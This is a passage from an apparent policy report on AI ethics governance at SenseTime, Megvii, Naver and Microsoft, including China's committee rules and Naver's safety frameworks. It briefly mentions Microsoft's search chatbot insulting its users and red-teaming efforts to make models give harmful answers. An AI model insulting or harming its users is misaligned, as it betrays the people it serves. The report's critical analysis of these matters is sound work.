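Before release, the team reopens the ticket and supplies information on each point. The camera can go on sale only if it passes; otherwise, the team fixes the problems and applies again. SenseTime has tools that could help, including a platform that attacks a model to find out how easily someone could fool it. Such tests would reveal whether a camera confuses one person with another, but not whether the police should be searching for someone.

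After the sale, the ethics staff follow up on every E3 product and on selected E2 products. They can ask the team for documents or have it arrange research with customers and users. SenseTime says in its sustainability report for 2024 that it regularly visits customers or consumers to confirm that a product has caused no ethical problems. The customer for this camera is the police. The people it films can use a feedback channel on SenseTime's website, but they would need to know that SenseTime made the camera.

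According to the 2022 white paper, SenseTime can reject a proposal, halt a project in development or withdraw a product already in use. If a follow-up visit revealed that a software update had restored the ethnicity search, the company could therefore withdraw the system. Withdrawing a system that a police force has paid for would cost far more than rejecting a proposal, so it would be the best evidence that the committee can actually block products.

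### No count of rejected products

The 2022 white paper, the 2025 handbook and the ethics sections of SenseTime's sustainability reports for 2024 and 2025 do not include the number of products the company has rejected, halted or withdrawn. SenseTime does publish other figures, such as the number of technical standards related to AI ethics it has contributed to (34 by the end of 2024).

The white paper's chapter on ethical product design has a single example, a chess-playing robot for families that SenseTime had launched the month before. The company presents the robot as a way to get children away from screens. A city surveillance contract would have been a better test of the procedure.

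An external auditor examined SenseTime's ethics review system in 2024, including individual review projects, but the company's report for that year omits the findings. In January 2025 SenseTime passed a pilot certification for ethics committees that China's science ministry and market regulator had launched together. The certificate covers the committee's management system, so it doesn't show whether the committee ever rejects a project.

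SenseTime's goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on its ethics reviews, so it may publish a count of rejected projects. If a team removes an ethnicity search from its product and then gets approval, SenseTime could record either a rejection or a success. A total of zero rejections could mean that the committee never refuses anything, or that teams have learned not to propose what it would refuse. Naming one product that was stopped, with the date and the reason, would be more informative than a total.

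### SenseTime's surveillance business

The doubts about SenseTime mostly concern Xinjiang, the north-west Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati, 2021), a study for the German research institute MERICS, reports that China was holding at least one million Muslims in detention camps there. It names SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk among the firms linked to software for tracking minorities.

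SenseTime had a joint venture in Xinjiang with Leon Technology, a local security company. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold its 51% stake to Leon. The New York Times reported the same month that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, and named SenseTime as one of the companies behind the technology. A SenseTime spokeswoman told the newspaper that the relevant teams were not aware of such a use.

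Leaving the joint venture is the clearest case of SenseTime giving up ethically risky business. The ethics committee played no part in the decision, because it was formed nine months later. Press attention and the threat of American sanctions are more likely reasons.

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to SenseTime, Megvii and six other Chinese companies, saying they were implicated in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime set up its committee three months later. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime as the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury justified the ban by saying that SenseTime had developed programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on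 Uyghurs, and cited a patent application as evidence.

SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said they reflected a misperception of the company. It postponed the share sale but completed it before the end of the month. In January 2021, it had responded to a BBC question about the July 2019 patent application by calling the mention of Uyghurs regrettable and promising to update the text.

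The joint venture and the patent application predate the committee, so they show that SenseTime had good reason to want one by January 2020, but not that the committee approved a product for recognising Uyghurs. The company has been reluctant to discuss the subject since then. Its 2022 white paper acknowledges public concern about the misuse of biometric recognition but doesn't mention Xinjiang or the sanctions.

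### Megvii, from the "Uyghur alert" to its disclosure

Three Tsinghua University graduates founded Megvii in Beijing in 2011. The company became known for Face++, a platform that checks people's identities from their faces. In 2017, according to Arcesati, Megvii became a technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang.

The most damaging document is a report dated 8 January 2018 on an interoperability test, in which the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei checked whether Megvii's face-recognition software worked with Huawei's cameras, servers and storage. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), an investigation by the video-surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that the report listed dozens of "basic functions" that Huawei had verified. Megvii's software passed the test for one called "Uyghur alert", and another for whether it could determine a person's ethnicity.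 The system could retrieve the ten seconds of video before and after it identified a Uyghur, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*. The test report contained no information about where, if anywhere, the software had been used.

Megvii (2019) published six principles for AI on 8 July 2019, while the report was still secret. The company stated that "we do not weaponize our technologies". It also said that developers should minimise systematic bias, that AI should be available to everyone regardless of race, and that anyone who found an error or harm should acknowledge it and deal with it promptly. According to Arcesati, Megvii introduced a code of conduct for employees and rules for customers that month. It also argued that it couldn't prevent other people from misusing its technology.

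Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong that August, and its prospectus had a separate section on ethics. Dai reported in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that an ethics committee would advise the board and that employees could raise concerns with it in confidence. The chief executive, Yin Qi, told investors, "These are real policies, not mere words," though he added that these were early days.

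The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had never joined. He said Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and he had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". Megvii may have printed his name while waiting for his answer, which would be careless rather than dishonest. Even so, investors read about a member the committee didn't have. His account is also hard to reconcile with Yin's claim, reported by Xinmin Weekly (2020), that in July 2019 Megvii had become the first Chinese AI company with a governance committee. If Lagarrigue is right, the committee had not yet assembled then.

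The American sanctions followed in October, and the share sale failed. In January 2020 Megvii founded its in-house policy institute, the AI Governance Research Institute. Arcesati records the founding but mentions no publication by the institute and no product that it changed, so there is little evidence of its influence to weigh against Megvii's sales. At a Shanghai conference that July, Yin gave a business reason for taking governance seriously, comparing conflicts between AI and the law or ethics to time bombs that could destroy a company.

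On 8 December 2020, IPVM revealed the test report. Huawei had marked it confidential but left it on its public website, and deleted it after IPVM asked for comment. Huawei and Megvii both accepted that the document was genuine, according to Biometric Update, which cited the Washington Post. Huawei said it was "simply a test" and that nobody had used the system in the real world. It later said it didn't develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story slander.

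Huawei faced most of the visible consequences. Its head of communications in Denmark resigned, and the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with the company, while Megvii had no similar deal with a famous footballer.

### Was Megvii hypocritical?

The test took place exactly eighteen months before Megvii published its principles, so it can't show that the company broke them. The same two documents would exist if Megvii had built an ethnicity alarm, changed its mind and then written the principles. The order of events also matters for Arcesati's study. A chart there describes Megvii as leading on ethics "while developing minority recognition software", but several of its entries give the date of a news report rather than the date of the work it exposed.

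To show that Megvii was hypocritical about the product, a critic would need a contract, price list or software version from after July 2019 that still included the alarm. Megvii could have cleared itself by saying when it removed the function.

Megvii's principles also permit more than they seem to. The company promised to reduce bias and to make AI available to people of every race, but it didn't rule out identifying people's race. An alarm that identified Uyghurs with perfect accuracy would satisfy a narrow reading of the fairness principle, yet it would harm the people it identified far more than an inaccurate alarm would.

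Megvii's reply in December 2020 is a better basis for the charge, because it shows decoupling regardless of when the alarm was built. By then the company had been saying publicly for more than a year that harms should be acknowledged promptly. Yet it denied the general accusation and declined to explain the particular function, even though it accepted that the document was real. Megvii was a little more forthcoming the following month, when the BBC asked about a 2019 patent application that mentioned Uyghurs. It said it would withdraw the application.

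### What the MERICS study adds

Arcesati examined the whole field of AI ethics in China, including universities, government bodies and public opinion. She took the companies' principles and research as evidence of good intentions, but most companies lacked procedures for acting on those intentions. Megvii was one of the few that had created any, though it was unclear what, if anything, its committee had changed.

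Arcesati acknowledges that companies everywhere publish principles and then neglect them, but the Chinese state makes the problem worse because it is both regulator and customer. A firm that refuses to build an ethnicity search may lose a contract and annoy its regulator. Arcesati found that even Alibaba had developed software that could detect Uyghurs.

The study also offers a reason the people involved may see no contradiction. The Communist Party ranks security and stability above individual privacy and rights. A reviewer who shares that ranking may conclude that a camera is good for society if it helps police watch a group the Party regards as dangerous. SenseTime's committee could then follow its procedure honestly at every stage and still approve the camera.

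Public anger has had more effect in some other cases. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued it for using face recognition at the entrance and won, and the case started a wide debate about collecting facial data. Several cities have since restricted face recognition or considered doing so. But privacy rules that bind companies leave the police largely free, so the public has the least influence over the police, who are the most important customers here.

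### China makes the committees a legal duty

SenseTime and Megvii set up their committees voluntarily. In 2023, the state began to make such committees compulsory through general rules on ethics review in science and technology, which require an organisation working on AI to have one if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. According to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the organisation must also make its review system and procedures public. SenseTime's flowchart fits that requirement, which doesn't cover the number of rejections.

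Ten government departments then issued a version specifically for AI, which the industry ministry announced on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). It is a trial measure, but under the official Chinese text, dated 20 March, it took effect on the day it was issued.

The duty to set up a committee became firmer during drafting. In the August 2025 draft, which appears in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), it applied only to organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". The final text drops that phrase and refers to the 2023 rules. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) concludes that every company developing AI now needs a committee. That is probably too broad, because the 2023 duty depends on how sensitive the research is, and an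 organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an outside service centre.

Much of the new procedure will be familiar to SenseTime. Before starting work, a team submits an application describing its data, algorithms, intended uses and ethical risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it with reasons. It checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

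The larger change is that a company now has to give its committee staff, offices and money, and protect its independence. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 rules also require at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation; SenseTime's committee had six in 2022. The company has to register its committee with the state and report on its work each year. Violations can lead to penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research.

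Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a government department selects. The requirement covers systems that can sway public opinion, systems that merge humans with machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour or health, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. The imagined street camera would probably not need this review as long as a police officer decides what to do about each match, so SenseTime's own committee would make the final decision. If the camera did need the second review, one part of the government would be judging a product that another part wanted to buy.

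The measures require reviewers to check for bias and discrimination but don't mention searching for people by ethnicity. They also mainly cover research and development. A committee can ask who is likely to use a system and can end a project whose risks have changed, but the rules don't list forbidden customers.

It will now be harder to tell whether an in-house committee influences its company. If SenseTime drops a feature after a review in 2027, the law will be an obvious alternative explanation. SenseTime and Megvii may themselves have had some influence on the state. A Megvii executive sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee, and the 2026 measures encourage the kind of certification that SenseTime had helped to pilot. But hospitals have long used ethics boards that review research in advance and can suspend it, so officials could have taken the idea from them instead.

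The industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in regions that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The committees' annual reports may be more useful for judging whether reviews stop any projects. If SenseTime's report lists the projects its committee refused, officials will have the number of refusals, which the company's handbook omits.

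## Naver's Future AI Center and its safety framework in South Korea

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine, sells advertising, shopping and cloud services, and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. In June 2024 it published an AI Safety Framework that, unlike Tencent's ARCC principles, describes a kind of system that Naver should not release at all. Two years later Naver replaced the framework with one that leaves this instruction out. By then Ha Jung-woo, who had led the company's Future AI Center, had gone to work for South Korea's president.

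### What the center did

Naver created the Future AI Center on 1 January 2024. The center reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and Ha ran it while also heading AI innovation at Naver's cloud subsidiary. He oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The center was meant to advance the technology as well as make it safer. This arrangement gave it expertise and access to the chief executive, but also a reason to want new models to succeed.

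Much of the center's visible policy work was with outside bodies. Asia Business Daily reported that Ha advised on an international AI safety report through video meetings. In 2024 Naver helped MLCommons, an industry consortium, develop safety tests and joined a coalition that sets standards for marking AI-generated content. Ha commented on this work as head of the center in a Naver press release.

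Several of Naver's safety practices are older than the center. The company had a red team from 2021, the year it wrote its AI ethics principles with Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative. In 2022 it introduced CHEC, an ethics consultation for new services. When Naver presented CHEC at a United Nations event in December 2024, it sent a lawyer from its policy and risk management division, not someone from the center. The center therefore shared its policy role with an older department.

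Naver credits no author for its 2024 framework, but the Future AI Center probably helped to write it, since the center was the company's dedicated safety unit and has a named role in the text. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, promised the framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May, and the company announced it on 17 June.

The center has a limited role under these rules, with no blocking power. It brings teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group decides which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. If the working group disagreed with Ha about a model, his best option was presumably to go to the chief executive.

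### When to test a model and when to withhold it

In the framework, Naver (2024) distinguishes two dangers, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse means using AI to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise using a system against its original purpose.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist or will arrive in the next few years, every three months, or sooner if performance grows sixfold. Because performance is hard to measure with a single number, Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator. Ordinary "hyper-scale" systems have no evaluation cycle. Naver doesn't specify whether HyperCLOVA X, its main model, is frontier or hyper-scale, so it is unclear whether the timetable applies to it. The timetable also doesn't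 define a failing result.

For misuse, the framework has a matrix that depends on what a system is for and how badly it needs safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Release, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not release |

Naver gives only one example of a special use, biochemical weaponisation, and says the "do not release" case may arise "in theory".

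METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared Naver's framework with those of other developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counted Naver among the nine companies that specify how often they evaluate models and the twelve that have accountability measures. Naver was not among the eight with conditions for halting development, which include Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) and Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy). Naver's matrix can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it doesn't require engineers to stop training it.

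### An invented model that passes the trigger

Suppose that on 1 January Naver evaluates a frontier model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train, and the next evaluation is due on 1 April. On 10 February, engineers finish a successor that took 8 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is more than six times as many, so Naver should evaluate the successor at once. If it had taken 5 × 10²⁴, the evaluation could have waited until April.

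The result is less clear if the engineers build two successors in February, each with three times the computing of the model before it. The second uses nine times as much computing as the model Naver evaluated in January, but only three times as much as the first. Naver doesn't specify which comparison counts. Measuring computing can also fail to detect an improvement, because better training data may make a model much more capable with the same amount of computing.

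With steady growth, the sixfold rule would rarely matter, because performance would have to grow more than sixfold every quarter, or more than 1,296-fold (6⁴) a year, to trigger an evaluation before the scheduled quarterly one. The rule is useful mainly when a company makes a sudden jump in performance.

Now suppose the February model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent. It is a general-purpose assistant with a high need for guardrails, so Naver must withhold it. Engineers train it to refuse such requests, and the red team attacks it again. If the safeguards work, Naver can release the model and monitor how people use it.

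If a government laboratory then asks for a version without the refusals, Naver should decline, however trustworthy the laboratory is, because that version is a special-purpose system that still needs guardrails. This part of the matrix is a good test of the framework because the refusal would be specific and costly.

### The record on HyperCLOVA X

Naver published safety scores for HyperCLOVA X in a technical report in April 2024, two months before it announced the framework. The model did better than other language models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, but the results were Naver's own. Naver also held a red-teaming challenge that month, in which participants tried to make language models produce biased, false, illegal or otherwise harmful answers.

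Naver's researchers and their partners have also built tests for Korean society that cover sensitive questions and social bias, and the company applies them to HyperCLOVA X. Naver has made parts of this work public for others to use. The tests are valuable because a test written for Americans could easily miss a Korean prejudice. But they have little to do with weapons or loss of control, which were the framework's main focus.

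If Naver treated HyperCLOVA X as frontier AI, it should have completed about eight quarterly evaluations before it replaced the framework in July 2026. The replacement contains no results from these evaluations and names no HyperCLOVA X release that Naver delayed, restricted or changed. Every model may have passed, or Naver may have classed its models as hyper-scale and never started the quarterly cycle. The framework describes only what Naver intended to do, so only other company documents could settle this.

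In June 2026 Naver Cloud unveiled HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model optimised for the South Korean armed forces to run on equipment such as drones and tactical vehicles. It would have been a harder case for Naver's safety framework. The OECD's incident monitor classed it as a hazard in *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* (2026), but noted that it had caused no harm.

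The 2024 framework still applied that month. A model for soldiers looks like a special-purpose system, so Naver should have either limited it to authorised users or not released it, depending on how much it needed guardrails. Naver's defenders could reply that analysing images for a drone crew is very different from designing a weapon, and that soldiers who use a military model as intended aren't misusing it. Both views are arguable, but Naver could show that it took the matrix seriously by publishing which cell it put the model in and why.

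### Ha Jung-woo goes to the president's office

On 15 June 2025, President Lee Jae-myung made Ha his first senior secretary for AI. 비즈한국's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* describes him as a pragmatist with experience in technology, policy and service planning, and links the appointment to a pledge to obtain 50,000 advanced AI chips.

The president's office gave a reason for Ha's appointment that had little to do with safety. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, called Ha "a pioneering figure advocating for Sovereign AI", according to AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver’s Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief*. Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should have its own AI, suited to its language and culture. As a leading Korean developer, Naver had a commercial interest in the idea. The title of its June 2024 press release presented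 its safety framework as a way to build a "secure sovereign AI ecosystem".

The new post gave Ha far more reach than the center had. The holder of the post chairs a council of the vice-ministers responsible for AI in their ministries. The council discussed the government's draft AI action plan for 2026–2028, which covers regulatory reform, defence, computing and home-grown models. A company unit can therefore influence national policy when one of its staff becomes a policymaker, even if no official adopts its papers.

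Ha's presence in government did not guarantee success for Naver, his former employer. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from a state project to develop independent Korean models, after an evaluation that considered whether companies had built their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that Naver had been a strong contender.

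Before he left, Ha had also called for a basic law at a July 2024 seminar on the proposed AI Basic Act and suggested proceeding step by step if parliament couldn't pass it immediately, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*. Parliament passed the Act that December, six months before his appointment, so he can't have secured its passage from the president's office. He may have helped as an industry advocate, but the government was already backing legislation.

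### The AI Basic Act and the second framework

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, and to mark artificial sound, images and video that people could mistake for real. Companies that provide "high-impact AI", which includes systems used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage the systems' risks, protect users and keep a human in charge. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times as many as the invented January model, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

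Naver already had ethics principles, a consultation process for new services, and board oversight of AI risks, so the Act didn't prompt them. The Act had more influence on the new framework, ASF 2.0, which Naver (2026) published on 7 July. Naver cites the Act as one reason for the revision and uses its definition of high-impact AI to decide which services belong to a "special domain". Naver's promise to give users clear notice of realistic AI-generated content closely follows the Act.

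Under ASF 2.0, Naver assesses whether a service could endanger life, cause economic loss or discriminate unfairly, and whether the harm would fall on users, other members of society, or businesses and others in the wider AI ecosystem. These risks are much closer to the harms that a search or shopping service might cause. The company-wide review, now called CHEC 2.0, runs from planning until after launch.

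ASF 2.0 drops the loss-of-control category, the three-month cycle and the sixfold rule, which were the stricter parts of the 2024 framework. For a service in the highest risk group, Naver must carry out an impact assessment before launch and keep evaluating the service afterwards. Naver still decides whether a service meets its safety standards and can refuse to launch it, but the framework no longer specifies any case in which Naver must refuse.

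A change in business strategy is a better explanation for these removals than the Act, which didn't require them. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, argued that the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine many models and reach tens of millions of people. Naver had adopted a plan to put AI into its existing services, and the safety framework followed that plan.

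The new framework may also have a gap for military systems. The Act exempts AI used only for national defence, so such a system may not count as high-impact and might then fall outside Naver's special domain. On the day Naver published ASF 2.0, ZDNet Korea reported that Naver and the aircraft maker KAI would build the "brain" of fighter jets and drones, according to a headline listed beside 박 (2026), *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*.

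Responsibility for safety also moved in March 2026, when Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief responsibility officer, Yoo Bongseok, who had previously run the policy and risk management division. ASF 2.0 doesn't mention the Future AI Center. The AI Safety Center supports the product teams while keeping what Naver calls its "independence", but the board still makes the final decision. A unit under a risk executive may have less incentive to promote new models than one that also develops them, though it is a step further from the chief executive.

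### Korean critics and outside checks

Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab, a search feature launched in June 2026, at every stage from design to release. In September it published a progress report on how it applies ASF 2.0 to its services (정, 2026, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*). The company divides the risks into 110 items and has run about 10,000 checks (이데일리, 2026, *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증*). These figures suggest a lot of work, but they all come from Naver.

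One argument for the new approach is that the same model carries different risks in a weather service and a shopping agent. 유 (2026) reports in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* that Naver and its rival Kakao are expanding their safety work in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and combining their own tests with outside verification.

A more critical article, *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (2026), describes AI safety as an exclusive league in which the companies with the most advanced models also help set the tests and standards. If Naver isn't a frontier developer, dropping the rules on loss of control may simply be honest, but it also leaves its foreign competitors to set those rules.

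Kim Myung-joo heads South Korea's state-run AI Safety Institute. In 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he warned that AI can harm people who never use it and argued that the public needs somewhere to take new worries. ASF 2.0 includes members of society among those it protects, but the feedback channels it describes are for users.

Kim's institute could supply some of the missing evidence. According to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026), the institute had kept its safety evaluations of Korean and foreign models private since it opened in November 2024, but decided in June 2026 to publish them gradually. If it publishes scores for HyperCLOVA X, outsiders can compare them with Naver's own.

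## Microsoft: an advisory committee, a policy office and the rules they wrote

Microsoft has spread this work across three groups rather than a single policy institute. A committee called Aether studies the risks of AI and advises executives, while the Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and reviews its riskier products. The third group, the Ethics and Society team, helped designers apply the rules until Microsoft closed it in March 2023. The clearest case so far of an internal rule changing a product came in 2022, when Microsoft began withdrawing software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. But eight months later, the company launched a search chatbot that insulted its users.

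### Who advises and who decides

Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) dates from 2017 and has no blocking power. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, the senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, said the company had cut off significant sales because of its advice, but he didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't check this. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes a more modest effect that is easier to trace. Aether wrote guidance on security threats specific to AI, and Microsoft added it to its instructions for threat modelling, which every product team has to carry out.

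The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019 and led by Natasha Crampton, has more formal power. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the office defines "restricted" uses of AI, which Microsoft limits or forbids, and product teams must notify it of "sensitive" uses. When a new risk appears, the office drafts a policy and consults researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team builds tools that help product teams comply.

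The Ethics and Society team worked much closer to the products. Its engineers, designers and philosophers invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. The team's job was to show colleagues how the office's principles applied. One former member told the technology newsletter Platformer that colleagues would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

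A Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets quarterly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Scott is also the executive in charge of AI, so he is responsible for both releasing products and holding them back.

### How a product goes through review

Copilot for Security, an AI tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, shows how the process is meant to work. Early in development, the product team completed an impact assessment with the help of a "champion", an employee in the same division who knows the rules. They saw that the tool might count as a sensitive use, which is one that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights.

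The office's Sensitive Uses team agreed and helped the product team list the risks. One was that analysts would come across offensive messages and malicious code. Filtering these out would have made the tool useless, since analysts need to read them, so the team decided to display them only when an analyst asked. It also reworded messages in the product to discourage people from trusting the AI too much. As Microsoft released the tool in phases, the team dealt with new problems every week.

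Harder cases go to a panel that includes specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security. If reviewers find a gap in a generative AI product, they work with the product team and its leaders to agree on a remedy. This seems closer to negotiation than a veto, although a restricted use can't go ahead.

The changes to Copilot for Security probably made it more attractive to buyers, so they are weak evidence that the office's decisions can cost Microsoft money. A lost sale would be better evidence. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy some applications after sensitive-use reviews, including face recognition that a California police force had requested for officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras. This refusal was specific and lost Microsoft some business,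 but the explanation for it comes from Microsoft itself.

### The Azure Face withdrawal

Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for building AI systems, in 2019. The company later concluded that the standard was too vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. After two years of work, Microsoft published the 27-page second version on 21 June 2022 (Fortune, 2022). It requires, among other things, that a system be fit for purpose, meaning that it solves the problem it is meant to solve.

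Azure Face, a service that lets other companies add face analysis to their software, had trouble meeting this requirement. Microsoft claimed it could estimate emotions, but a smile is poor evidence of happiness, and people in different cultures show their feelings differently. Microsoft announced the following changes on the day it published the Standard.

| Capability | Who could use it after the change |
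|---|---|
| Estimating emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | No new customers; existing customers until June 2023 |
| Recognising a particular person's face | Customers whose use Microsoft has approved |
| Creating a synthetic copy of a person's voice | Customers whose use Microsoft has approved |
| Detecting that an image contains a face, or that it is blurred | Anyone |

Microsoft gave existing face recognition customers a year to apply and said that those whose use it had not approved would lose access after 30 June 2023. The company kept the withdrawn estimates in Seeing AI, its app for blind people, which describes the people around the user. According to Azure's later documentation, Microsoft had retired the emotion and gender estimates completely, but customers with a responsible use could still request the other estimates.

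Microsoft modelled its limits on face recognition partly on earlier limits on a synthetic voice service. Crampton wrote that a sensitive-use review of the service, Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real speaker, had led the company to restrict who could buy it. This is fairly good evidence of influence, because reviewers worked out a solution for one product, the Standard made it more general, and another product team had to adopt it. Both sets of limits were still in force in 2025. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes strict criteria that government agencies had to meet to use face recognition, and a ban on using the voice service to impersonate politicians in misleading ways.

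Outsiders had criticised the technology long before Microsoft changed it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of about one in five darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. Psychologists disputed the idea that faces reliably reveal emotions. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the campaign group Fight for the Future had urged Zoom early that year not to add emotion detection, and that Amazon and Meta had already cut back their use of face recognition. Crampton credited experts inside and outside Microsoft with raising the problems with emotion inference.

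The best reason to think the Standard made a difference is that Amazon and Google faced much of the same criticism and kept offering emotion estimates through their cloud services. Outside pressure alone would not explain why Microsoft stopped. Any customer could also confirm that the feature was gone without relying on Microsoft's word. However, removing it probably cost Microsoft little. Emotion estimates were a minor feature of a minor product, and there is no sign that Microsoft gave up much revenue.

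The withdrawal also applied only to Azure Face, as Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out. For its other systems, Microsoft promised only to analyse emotion inference carefully, which the researchers considered a much weaker commitment.

The concern did carry over to at least one later product. When Microsoft tested Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech, it guessed sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the figure to 0.4%. But the model is open, so a developer who downloads it can leave the instruction out.

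### What the case numbers show

Microsoft's annual transparency reports give the number of submissions to its Sensitive Uses team. The team received 300 in 2023, nearly 70% of them about generative AI, and had received more than 900 since 2019. In 2024, 77% involved generative AI. The team received more than 450 submissions from July 2025 to June 2026, bringing the total to over 1,900, according to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). More than 30% of the cases in that period involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

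If the first total runs to the end of 2023, these figures leave about 550 submissions for the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025, or roughly 370 a year. The annual rate would then have risen from 300 to about 370 and then to 450. Microsoft's separate reviews of generative AI products grew much faster, from just over 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the latest twelve months. Many of those reviews may have covered minor updates, since teams often resubmit a product when they give it a newer model. Teams may also have become less inclined to classify a product as sensitive.

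These totals measure the reviewers' workload. As with SenseTime, a count of refusals would be more useful.

Microsoft describes some of the changes that reviewers obtained. Copilot Voice, a talking assistant, blocks its own output if its voice drifts too far from those the user can choose, because the underlying model might otherwise imitate a real person. Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report, is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, won't assess an individual employee's performance and needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything.

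The last of these refusals may cost Microsoft sales, since some managers would presumably pay for software that rates their staff. A sensible product team might have taken the other precautions anyway. Microsoft also chose the examples, and it had little reason to include a review that went badly.

### The end of the Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team and moved most of its members to other jobs, leaving about seven. On 6 March 2023 the company told the rest in an online meeting that it was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

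Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* drew on a recording of a meeting held after the reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team at the meeting that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery replied, "I don't think I will." He said the team was evolving rather than disappearing, because more of its work would now happen inside the product teams.

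The recording is unusually good evidence because an executive is explaining the decision to colleagues rather than to the press. It also shows the weakness of the council's design. Scott co-led the council, which was supposed to oversee responsible AI, and Montgomery cited his demand for speed as one reason for breaking up a team that worked on it.

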